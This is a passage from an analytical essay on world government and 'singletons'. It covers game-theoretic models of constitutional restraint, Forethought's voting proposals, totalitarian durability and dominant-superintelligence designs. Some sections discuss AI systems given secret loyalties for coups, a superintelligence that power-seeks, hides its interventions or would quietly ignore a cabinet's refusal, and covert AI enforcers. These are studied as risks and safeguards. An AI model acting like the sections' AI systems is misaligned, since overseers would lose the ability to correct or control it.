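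As historical evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago and has fewer than 200 now. If the number kept falling by the same average percentage each year, it would take roughly another 3,300 years to reach one. Wendt's guess is much shorter, so it has to rest on his theory about weapons and recognition. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the claim that a world state is inevitable, arguing that very little except death lies beyond human will.

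Wendt draws on Daniel Deudney, who argued that nuclear weapons leave states as exposed as individuals without a government. Deudney has since rejected the world state as impractical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes a "negarchic" order, in which states are bound by mutual restraint and obligation without a ruler above them. They might, for instance, station inspectors in each other's missile bases and build launch systems that need the consent of two countries.

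An order of this kind has no central office for a tyrant to seize, but it can act against a defector only if enough of the others agree in time. If they could reliably and permanently agree in time, the order would be a singleton without a government. Deudney and Wendt are also closer than they look, since Wendt's world state needs a procedure for making binding decisions but no single leader or army.

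### What makes rulers obey

A world government would have no neighbours to punish it for abandoning its constitution, so all pressure on it would have to come from inside. *Singleton* asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen without a mass exodus. It also notes that history has no good example of a large, isolated, modern democracy.

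Kant thought that even a "nation of devils" could live under good laws, if the devils were rational enough to arrange their selfish desires so that each checked the others. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models how this could work, using a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can respect everyone's rights or violate those of one group, for example by taking its property. Each group then decides whether to resist, at some loss to itself. The ruler falls if both groups resist, but survives and keeps the property if either acquiesces.

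Suppose, for example, that the ruler takes 3 units of wealth from group A and gives 1 of them to group B, and that resistance costs each group 1 unit. If B resists, it gives up its bribe and spends 1 unit resisting, so it is 2 units worse off than if it does nothing. Group A can see this, so it does not waste a unit resisting alone. The ruler succeeds, although the two groups could have removed him together.

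If the same people face each other every year, B may think differently. Suppose the ruler pays no bribes and, once he has got away with one theft, picks his victim each year by tossing a coin. Each group then expects to lose 1.5 units a year. Let *d* be the value B places on a unit next year compared with a unit now, and suppose that it discounts each later year by the same factor. Resisting today is worthwhile if

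1.5 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) ≥ 1,

which holds whenever *d* is at least 0.4. Even a rather impatient group would help its neighbour.

One group would resist only if it expected the other to resist as well. The two groups must also agree on what counts as a violation, and people naturally disagree about taxes, land and religion. A constitution can settle this disagreement by drawing a line in advance. When a ruler cancels an election that the constitution requires, each citizen knows that the others have seen the same breach and may be ready to act. The limits are then self-enforcing, because officials who cross them lose their positions. Weingast concludes that a democracy is stable only if respecting its limits is in the officials' own interest.

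*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), which Weingast co-wrote, criticises the habit of equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. It cites two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries. World federalists who hope to begin with a court and a police force have reason to worry about those failures.

The balance also fails if one group expects the ruler always to favour it. If B knows that the ruler will rob A every year and share the proceeds with B, then B will not help A, however patient it is. A world government would have this problem if a permanent majority, united by religion or region, never expected to lose. It would be safer if people who disagreed about trade were allies on migration, because each group could then imagine being the next victim.

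### A hundred groups, or an army of machines

The problem becomes harder when the groups span the world. Imagine a hundred equal groups and a ruler who robs one of them at random each year. Each group now expects to lose only 0.03 units a year. If each group still loses 1 unit by resisting, resistance is worthwhile only when *d* is at least 0.97, so the groups have to be extremely patient. With eight billion people, each group would have 80 million members, and a ruler could ruin one of them while 99 per cent of humanity carried on as usual.

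If the hundred groups split the original total burden of 2 equally, each would bear 0.02, and the required patience would fall back to 0.4. But each group would then make little difference to the outcome, so it would be tempted to leave resistance to the others. The groups would also be reading about the violation in different languages, from news services that might not agree that it had happened.

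A federation makes this easier because its members already have parliaments, officials and police who can organise people. Wendt leaves armies with the member states, and these could also resist a central government that broke the constitution, but they could equally help a region break away. A federation needs strong members to restrain its government, but with strong members it may not be able to keep its supremacy.

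Machines could remove the restraint altogether. In the model, the ruler needs citizens to fight for him, work and pay taxes, so he falls when everyone resists. If machines did the fighting and the work, he could lose every citizen's support and stay in power. The constitution would then have to build its limits into how the machines are controlled. It might divide the authority to command them among officials from many countries, and have the machines refuse orders that a court had declared unlawful.

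This replaces a contest among billions of citizens with one among the people who hold the codes. A few dozen officials can quickly coordinate to defend the constitution if they want to, but a plotter also has far fewer people to bribe or threaten. The public would need a way to replace those officials without their consent.

### Rules that voters cannot change

A democracy could also end through its own procedures. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94, more than the required two-thirds majority, to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was not free, since the police had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and stormtroopers stood in the hall. Still, the episode persuaded many people that a constitution should put some things beyond the reach of any majority.

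West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity or the basic democratic and federal order. For such a clause to work, it must be impossible to repeal the clause first and abolish democracy afterwards, and somebody must be willing to enforce it. By the logic of Weingast's model, such a clause matters mainly because any attempt to remove it warns everyone at once.

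Entrenchment protects bad rules as effectively as good ones. The United States Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and forbade any amendment to that provision until the same year. Those restrictions expired, and countries can also escape bad constitutions by replacing them, which most do within decades. A successful singleton would prevent such a replacement, so an unwise clause that nobody could amend might last as long as the singleton did.

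That is a good reason to entrench only what later generations need to correct mistakes, such as regular elections, free speech, the right to form parties and a workable way to amend everything else. The constitution could protect less basic rules by requiring amendments to pass twice, with an election in between. This delay would prevent changes made in a brief panic but still let a lasting majority amend the rules.

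Some democracies go further and ban parties that want to abolish democracy. West Germany's constitutional court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 the court found that another far-right party opposed the constitutional order, but refused to ban it because it had no realistic prospect of overthrowing that order. This test reserves bans for serious cases, but it requires judges to predict how successful a party will become and act before it is too strong to stop.

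The power to ban parties is just as useful to people who want to avoid losing an election. In 2024 Thailand's constitutional court dissolved the Move Forward Party, which had won the most seats in the previous year's election, over its campaign to soften the law against insulting the monarchy. The judges said they were protecting the constitutional order. A party banned by a singleton's highest court would have no other court to appeal to, whereas Europeans whose national courts ban their party can appeal to the European Court of Human Rights. That court ruled in 1998 that Turkey had wrongly dissolved a communist party.

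A world constitution could require several independent bodies to approve a ban and make every ban expire unless they renewed it. Both measures make abuse harder but slow the response to a real threat. Guardians are worth having only if they are less likely to destroy democracy than the voters they restrain, and that depends largely on who appoints them.

### Who gets a vote

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) contains some of the most specific recent proposals for voting and membership. The note considers what would follow if the first project to build artificial general intelligence became so powerful that it turned into a world government. It describes its recommendations as weakly held and claims only that this possibility makes them more attractive.

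Forethought prefers a coalition of democratic countries as founders. It considers a global democracy infeasible, since the United States would have to give up so much power that it might decide to go ahead alone. Forethought also argues that including everyone would add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

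Votes protect the people who have them as well as bringing in new moral views, and this way of counting leaves out that protection. Forethought lists eight countries as the most likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They have about 750 million inhabitants, less than a tenth of humanity. In Weingast's terms, everyone else would be a group that the rulers could wrong as long as the voters acquiesced.

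The most controversial argument for the coalition is that global voting might increase the risk of authoritarianism. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, the figure was 31 per cent. The comparison is hard to check because the note does not name the survey and lists only 22 of the 24 countries, omitting the United States and Australia, which are both in the smaller group.

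Even if the figures are right, they measure what people think of a type of government for their own country. Someone in Kenya who would like a strong Kenyan president may be horrified by a strong world president. A bloc of 64 per cent could abolish elections if amendments needed only a simple majority, but would fall just short if they needed two thirds. Forethought's worry is therefore also a reason for entrenchment, which would protect a global democracy without excluding anybody.

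In 1949 the American campaigner Clarence Streit and his allies proposed a union of democracies that other nations could join once they had adopted representative government and protected individual liberty. The Soviet leadership condemned it as an attempt to strengthen the anti-communist bloc. Forethought warns that outsiders might take drastic action to prevent a world government, such as stealing the project's AI models or launching military strikes, and recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make those assurances credible once the coalition could defeat everyone else. A promise of future membership under fixed conditions might be worth more, because it would give outsiders a way to gain votes.

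Within the coalition, each country would have a fixed number of votes that reflected its size. Forethought calculates that if every country had the same number of votes instead, around a hundred smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

However, weighted votes can concentrate power. Forethought argues for putting many governments in charge, supposing that each leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If *n* leaders must conspire to make the coalition autocratic, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2^*n*, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

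But the formula gives the chance for four particular leaders, and conspirators could choose their partners. With equal votes, any five of the eight countries form a majority, and the chance that at least five leaders have such ambitions is about 1 per cent. If votes were proportional to today's populations, the United States would have about 45 per cent and would need only one partner from among Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada. The chance that the American leader and at least one of those five are willing is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 13 per cent, which is not much lower than the 20 per cent for a single ruler. A two-thirds rule would require at least three conspirators, but it would let the United States veto every amendment.

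These calculations assume that leaders become authoritarian independently. A war or a popular ideology could affect all eight at once, in which case no voting rule would help much.

Forethought wants the arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began this way. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.

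An interim charter needs a rule for what happens if talks on a permanent one fail. If the old terms simply continue, whoever benefits from them can refuse every proposal and make the arrangement permanent. If the charter lapses, the world may immediately lose its controls on weapons. The members could agree in advance on a fallback that none of them likes much, perhaps with more equal votes and new elections for every office. Intelsat's members could also leave or build their own satellites, but members of a singleton would be unable to set up a separate world government.

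### A bloc that doubles every year

Forethought would fix the votes because populations might one day grow very fast, through digital minds or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take over. Suppose a bloc starts with 5 per cent of voters and doubles every year while everyone else's numbers stay constant. After *t* years its share is

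5 × 2^*t* / (5 × 2^*t* + 95).

It reaches half when 2^*t* = 19, after about four years and three months. A two-thirds requirement would delay the takeover by only one year. The table compares this with fixed weights.

| Years | Bloc's share of voters | Bloc's share of votes if weights are fixed | Votes of one outsider, compared with one member of the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2 |
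| 2 | 17% | 5% | 4 |
| 3 | 30% | 5% | 8 |
| 4 | 46% | 5% | 16 |
| 5 | 63% | 5% | 32 |
| 10 | 98% | 5% | 1,024 |

Fixed weights prevent the takeover, but after ten years they leave 98 per cent of the population with 5 per cent of the votes. Forethought acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it. The result seems fair enough if the bloc created the new voters to win elections. But those voters may have had no part in the plan, and if they are people in every morally important sense, they have become an underclass.

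The weights could change slowly. If the bloc's weight could rise by at most 2 per cent a year while the other weights stayed the same, it would need about 149 years to draw level. This gives the others time to respond, but the bloc still wins if it keeps growing. Alternatively, a person who makes copies of himself could divide his vote among them. Copying would then bring no advantage, although the copies would inherit ever smaller fractions of a vote.

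Two chambers might work better, one with fixed voting weights and one that represents people equally. A law would need a majority in both. After five years the bloc could block new laws but could not pass any without outside support. The constitution would have to keep the inspectors' funding out of the annual budget, since the bloc could otherwise disarm the singleton by refusing to fund inspections.

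A direct limit on population growth would remove the problem at its source, but it would also give the world government power over who may have children or copy themselves. Few democracies would accept that power over biological humans. Even a strict limit would not be enough if designers could choose what new voters wanted.

### How little could a world democracy do?

A democratic world government could start with a narrow scope. Wendt's version regulates organised violence and leaves nearly everything else to the member states. But its constitution includes elections, so it must also protect the press, the opposition and the counting of votes, and once minds can be copied it must define who counts as a voter. These rules affect ordinary life more than the three prohibitions on weapons, rivals and departures do. They also apply inside each member state, at least where people vote in world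 elections, because a national dictator could otherwise deliver his country's votes to his preferred candidate.

Monitoring creates a sharper conflict, because the government has to look for secret weapons while a democracy needs secret ballots and an opposition that can plan its campaigns in private. If a weapon can fit in a kitchen, officials who monitor homes for weapons will also see who is organising against them. The constitution could put the inspectors under a body outside the governing party's control and let citizens examine the inspectors' records after some delay. These measures would subject officials to closer scrutiny than most states impose.

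The federation's reserve power must be enough to defeat any member or plausible group of members. In a democracy, that power must also be useless to anyone who tries to stay in office after losing an election. The federation can divide command, leave some forces with member states, or require consent from several governments before the central force moves. Each safeguard slows the response to a sudden threat, so a world democracy must either face slower threats or maintain larger forces than a singleton with one commander.

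A democratic world government may not stay small. *Singleton* describes growing centralisation as nearly universal in modern government, with countries gaining power over their regions and international bodies gaining power over countries. The essay presents this as an impression that historians should check, and adds that centralisation has not yet produced tyrannies. The United States fits the pattern, as federal spending has risen from about 3 per cent of the economy in 1929 to more than 20 per cent today, under a constitution that still lists the powers of Congress.

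Wars caused part of that growth, and a world government would have no foreign wars. Voters wanted much of the rest, including pensions and medical care, and a world government's voters could want the same. A power over weapons can also expand in small, reasonable steps, from missiles to laboratories to university biology courses, with a federal court approving each step.

A central government's power does not always grow. In 1867 Canada's founders gave the central government the power to disallow any provincial law, and it has not used that power since 1943. But Canada's provinces are strong, and Quebec has twice held a referendum on leaving. The members of a world federation could not threaten to leave and arm themselves, so they would need some other way to push back. A majority of member states might have the right to cancel a federal law, or every federal power beyond the control of weapons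 might expire after twenty years unless the members renewed it. The European Union offers little guidance, because its members have handed over trade, farming and in many cases their currency, but kept their armies. Wendt's federation would control the armies and leave the rest to its members, and nobody has yet tried to run a democracy that way.

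## A world dictatorship

In a world dictatorship, one person or a small group makes the final decisions, and no voter or court can lawfully replace them. A dictator does not need to divide command of his forces or protect an opposition, so he avoids many of the complications of a democratic singleton. But he cannot fight, collect taxes and guard prisons by himself, so his constitution lasts only while other people carry out his orders, and only if a successor with the same aims takes over when he dies.

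"The Totalitarian Threat", Bryan Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), examines how totalitarian regimes end. By "totalitarian" he means a regime that tries to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers, as the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China did. Authoritarian rulers are less ambitious and mostly want to stay in power.

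### How dictatorships have ended

Hitler fell only because he lost a war. According to Caplan, he faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator. His generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, and he might have ruled for life if he had listened to them.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their systems softened only after they died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party could hardly find a reliable veteran of Stalin's time to lead it, and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who soon lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power after a brief struggle and moved the country towards a market economy.

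Caplan argues that these systems changed because their leaders stopped believing in them, not because they did not work. They were most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could have carried on, but they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks the main reason was probably comparison with other countries. Senior officials saw more of the outside world than their subjects did, and they could tell that people there were richer and happier.

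Soldiers can end a dictatorship much faster. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and a firing squad shot him three days later.

Succession did not always end the dictatorship. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs China. Caplan's evidence is mainly about how long rulers stay totalitarian, and he notes that ordinary authoritarian rule has been quite durable. A world dictatorship that did not seek to remake human nature might therefore last longer than the regimes in his chapter.

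### A regime with no outside world

A totalitarian state has to choose between two dangers. If it allows contact with freer countries, its future leaders may lose faith in the system. If it cuts itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, it cannot borrow ideas from abroad and gradually falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

Caplan argues that a world regime would escape this choice. No foreign army could invade, and officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. The regime could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anybody. Stagnation might even help, because officials can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes are dangerous.

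Caplan mentions George Orwell's idea that foreign enemies help a regime keep up its ideological fervour. A world dictatorship would have no foreign enemies, so it would find this harder. Even without other countries for comparison, officials could compare provinces with one another, or the present with the past, unless the regime falsified its records. People under totalitarian rule are also afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If a singleton's inspectors were afraid to report a secret weapon, its defences would have a serious gap even if it had cameras everywhere.

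Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He also considers cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, which a government might use to breed obedient citizens. He puts the chance at 3 per cent if such screening exists and parents can use it freely, and at 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

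He admits that the figures involve guesswork and says he gives them to make disagreements clearer. They rest on his reading of a few regimes, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. They are also hard to reconcile with his claim that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If a single world state carries a 25 per cent risk, an overall risk of 5 per cent allows at most a 20 per cent chance that such a state will form. An even chance would alone push the overall risk above 12 per cent. He may be thinking of a loose world government over countries that stay nominally independent, but he doesn't say so.

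Caplan also expects that any world government would begin as a democracy and, if it became totalitarian at all, do so later. Bostrom's 2005 paper described another route, in which one country uses a technological breakthrough to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Which route is more likely matters for prevention, because safeguards inside a democratic world government would not stop a conqueror who never joined one.

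### If the ruler did not age

Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. But Anders Sandberg's estimate in *AGI and Lock-in* gives the average dictator only about four extra years.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this estimate should not reassure anyone about a singleton. Suppose that each year a dictator has a 7 per cent chance of being overthrown and a 3 per cent chance of dying of old age. He rules for ten years on average (1/0.10). Without ageing, the average rises to about fourteen years (1/0.07), which matches Sandberg's four extra years. If he aged but could not be overthrown, it would be about 33 years (1/0.03). If neither could happen, his rule would never end under these assumptions.

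Ending ageing therefore adds little while coups, revolts and invasions remain common, but it matters a great deal once a ruler has dealt with those threats. Sandberg's average comes from a world in which dictators had rivals at home and abroad. The Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. A ruler who did not age could still change his mind, but he would not die of old age.

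A ruler who expects to die could make his regime safer by choosing an heir early, but he would make his own position less secure. The heir would have a reason to seize power before the ruler dies, and ambitious officials would have someone else to follow. *Accessing the State*, a study of how autocrats create rules and procedures, treats rules about promotion and succession as a way to reduce a leader's personal authority by empowering other elites.

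### Why rulers accept limits

A ruler who needs supporters has to convince them that he will keep his promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models this with an island that yields a steady income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random. To defeat them, the ruler needs captains, who want a share of the income afterwards in return for the burden of fighting.

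In his main example, the island's income is 90 units a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5 units. Everyone discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. If both sides bring thirty captains, each side has an even chance of winning. A captain will then fight only if he expects at least 2.5 units a year while his leader rules. Paying thirty captains that much takes 75 units a year, five sixths of the island's income.

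Once the ruler has won, he is tempted to stop paying his captains. Keeping his promises is worth 100 units to him in discounted future income. If he instead keeps the whole 90 units a year and meets the next challenger alone, he will certainly lose that battle, but the income until then is worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they will not fight for him.

Myerson's solution is a court, where the captains meet regularly and find out how the ruler treats each of them. If they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, cheating gains him nothing and they can trust his promises. Like the citizens in Weingast's model, the captains must be ready to act together. Myerson uses the term "personal constitution" for the standards they hold the ruler to. It can come to include written laws if the captains would see a breach of those laws as a sign that he might cheat them next.

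In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) similarly conclude that parties and legislatures help a dictatorship survive by letting the ruler share power with his allies. This sharing works only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

The limits on a ruler weaken when he has no battles ahead of him. Myerson considers a "weak" court, whose members cannot depose the ruler and can only refuse to help him against the next challenger. He derives the maximum number of captains such a ruler can credibly promise to keep paying. With the other figures from the example, the maximum is about 57 if a challenger comes every five years, 6 if one comes every thousand years, and zero if one comes every ten thousand. It falls because a distant punishment matters little to a ruler who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year.

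A singleton by definition has no serious rivals, so a world dictator would have little to fear from supporters who could only abandon him in a future war. They could restrain him only if they could remove him themselves, and he would have good reason to prevent that by keeping them apart and suspicious of one another. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible both terrorised their own courtiers, but Myerson treats them as exceptions, because people who foresaw such treatment would not have helped a leader to power. The threat of withholding that help would no longer protect supporters once the last challenger was gone.

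Rule by a small group may not be much safer. In Myerson's model, oligarchs share the income equally, so each new member costs the others more than a hired captain would. In his example, they prefer a group of eighteen, whereas a single ruler would recruit thirty, and the gap grows as challenges become rarer. If twelve people ruled the world, removing one would increase each remaining member's share by 9 per cent, and the main thing stopping them would be the fear of being removed next.

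### Soldiers and officials who cannot defect

Every dictator so far has depended on people who might refuse an order. A clerk who loses a file or a colonel who stays in barracks can matter more than a clause in the constitution. Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out that rulers in both premodern and modern states have relied on administrators to carry out their policies, and study how this reliance can make governments respect legal limits.

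*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove a check on coups, which have always needed the cooperation of many people. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him personally. Someone who helps develop the machines could also give them a secret loyalty that shows only later, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for its own use. The paper is mainly about how a group could seize power in one country. To create a singleton, that group would still have to defeat or absorb everybody else.

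Loyal machines would remove the danger that destroyed Ceaușescu. It would also matter much less if insiders stopped believing in the regime, since a minister with doubts would have no human subordinates who might act on them. In Myerson's terms, the ruler would no longer need captains, so he could keep all of the island's income and would have no reason to tolerate a court.

The machines would not solve the succession problem by themselves. If they obeyed one man, somebody would have to decide whom they obeyed after his death, and whoever could change that instruction could take control of them. Engineers might also program the machines to obey someone of their own choosing. A ruler might need to trust only a few hundred technicians instead of a million soldiers, but one disloyal technician could do more harm than a disloyal regiment.

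The same technology could help the ruler's enemies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that automated officials and better surveillance could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain. It also warns of an "absent Leviathan", in which private groups with advanced AI grow too powerful for a state to govern. Only the first would be a world dictatorship, and to bring it about a ruler would have to keep others from getting the most powerful AI. Enforcing this rule against rivals would require him to control chips and software everywhere.

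Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems in armies and governments should follow the law and refuse to assist a coup. They also want auditors to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and several separate bodies to have access to the strongest systems. These safeguards have to be in place before anybody takes over, because a dictator would have no reason to keep systems that might disobey him.

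### A dictator who leaves people alone

A dictatorship does not have to control much of people's lives. Caplan says that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to change how people behaved. He concludes from the years after Stalin that a state can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. If that is 3,000 people in a population of 250 million, the same rate worldwide would mean jailing nearly 100,000 people a year. That is many victims, but a person who stayed out of politics might seldom notice the government.

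How much surveillance a dictator needs depends on whose cooperation he relies on. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. A ruler with human soldiers and officials could therefore concentrate on watching the people who might betray him. But some of today's students will become generals, so he would also have to check everyone who might rise that far. Caplan imagines regimes that use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the party, or that raise children in state orphanages. Each of these measures would move the singleton further from minimalism.

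A ruler whose machines were reliable could ignore what his subjects thought. He might forbid weapons, rivals and unauthorised departures, collect a small tax, and leave everything else to local communities. His world could have fewer formal rules than Wendt's federation, which must also protect elections. However, he would hold enormous power in reserve, and only his own wishes would keep him from using it.

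A dictator's successors might not share his aims. If each new ruler had a 90 per cent chance of being as restrained as the first, the chance that ten successors would all be that restrained would be about 35 per cent (0.9^10). Succession can also replace a brutal ruler with a milder one, as it did after Stalin and Mao, so a rule that made every successor resemble the founder would be welcome only if the founder was decent.

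A restrained founder could try to bind his successors by building machines that refused any order beyond a fixed list of powers. But the list would not bind him if he could still change it, or his successors if he gave each of them the same right. If nobody could change the list, and the machines were strong enough to enforce it against the ruler, they would hold final authority and he would no longer be a dictator.

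## A dominant superintelligence

A machine is the singleton when its decisions stand even if every human government objects. Bostrom's condition is that no other entity could threaten the machine's existence or "thwart its plans". Many arrangements give machines great power without meeting this condition. A president whose army, courts and tax office consisted entirely of machines would still be the ruler if they all stopped when she told them to.

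*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and two of them show the difference between a superintelligence that people control and one that governs them. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth and new technology, with good or bad results depending on who controls it. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The two machines could be equally capable, and a visitor might not be able to tell the two societies apart until the machine and the people had a serious dispute.

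The first society could gradually turn into the second. Suppose a cabinet asks a superintelligence for advice, finds that the advice is always good, and after thirty years approves every recommendation without reading it. The ministers still have the legal power to refuse. They remain the highest authority, however rarely they use that power, as long as the superintelligence would obey a refusal. If it wouldn't, then it already rules, and nobody will find out until the ministers refuse a recommendation.

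### An enforcer that nobody notices

The almost undetectable machine in Bostrom's 2005 paper would only guarantee security or carry out a few other minimal tasks of government. People might trade, quarrel and hold elections as they do now. If somebody tried to make a deadly virus, his order for equipment might never arrive, or his freezer might break down, and he might give up without suspecting anything.

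Bostrom suggests that a dominant superintelligence might even increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals. For example, it might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of something, keep the most successful and vary those again.

He also warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, which he lists as rigidity, lack of imagination, inefficiency, and a tendency to micromanage and to expand its own powers. He claims only that some singletons would have these faults and others might not. A machine could plausibly avoid several of them. Officials often apply rules rigidly because head office cannot examine every case, but a superintelligence could. Officials also defend their budgets because their careers depend on them, and a superintelligence would not have that motive because it would have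 no career.

Expansion is harder to rule out, because a machine could have reasons to expand other than ambition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Bostrom's later argument that a superintelligent agent may seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, and a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies tend to gain and keep power. A machine ordered to prevent every plot might cover the Earth with sensors, since each extra sensor would slightly reduce its chance of missing one. To prevent this, its mandate would have to specify how much risk to tolerate.

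Tegmark's "protector god" is a superintelligence that hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their lives. This secrecy creates two problems. A known law deters some criminals, but a hidden enforcer deters nobody, so it must detect and stop every plot itself. People also can't appeal against a mistake if they don't know that anyone made a decision. A superintelligence could avoid both problems by publishing its rules while still staying out of people's way.

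### Four designs

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one of the earliest designs, the "Sysop". The name is short for "system operator", the person who decides what each user of a shared computer may do. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a critic's recollection of a talk Yudkowsky gave around 2001, describes a superintelligence with absolute control that would keep people safe, prevent rogue AIs and manage civilisation. The critic objects that the Sysop would be a dictator, even if a benevolent one, and adds that Yudkowsky now wants nobody to build such a machine. The account is weak evidence for the details of the plan because it is hostile and was written more than twenty years after the talk.

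Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another, while interfering as little as necessary. In Conn's summary, robots slightly less intelligent than people are common and some people have merged with machines, but the prohibition has stopped technological progress for ever.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a temporary guardian about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology while people worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machines far surpass human minds. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Until then it would be strongly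 inhibited from changing its goals or quickly altering its own intelligence.

The AI Nanny is far from minimalist, since Goertzel would also have it help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a version designed to hold back the Singularity for ever, which would remove the main safeguard of the earlier plan.

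*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) presents a thought experiment about a machine that monitors everyone's mental states. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape, and leaves people free to commit lesser wrongs such as cheating on their taxes. When someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act, or has just decided on one, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea within nanoseconds, without his noticing.

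| Design | What the machine does | How long it rules | Who can change its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Keeps people safe, stops rogue AIs and manages civilisation | As long as it chooses, given absolute control | Only the machine, for the same reason |
| Gatekeeper | Prevents a second superintelligence | For ever | Nobody |
| AI Nanny (2011) | Restrains dangerous technology and helps to end disease and scarcity | At most 200 years | Nobody, though people may argue that it has misread them |
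| God Machine | Prevents murder, torture, rape and similar acts | No end date | An elected assembly, but only for borderline acts |

A shorter mandate gives the designers fewer chances to make a mistake. Goertzel's list has seven goals. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one error would be 52 per cent (1 − 0.9⁷), compared with 10 per cent for a gatekeeper with one goal. But the gatekeeper's designers would have less opportunity to correct an error, because nobody else could ever build a machine strong enough to overrule it.

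Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to build any of these machines safely. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably has goals good for humanity. Goertzel finds it implausible that the Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. A Friendly AI must keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, but the Nanny would stay roughly as it was. This removes one very difficult problem, though its builders would still have to give a machine cleverer than themselves the right goals before it took control.

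The Nanny's mandate also complicates the handover at the end. Goertzel would have it prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, and a more intelligent AI would be one of them. But somebody must develop the successor during those 200 years, so the Nanny has to decide which research prepares for the handover and which threatens its goals. If it also chose the successor, its judgment would shape what came afterwards.

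### The freedom to do wrong

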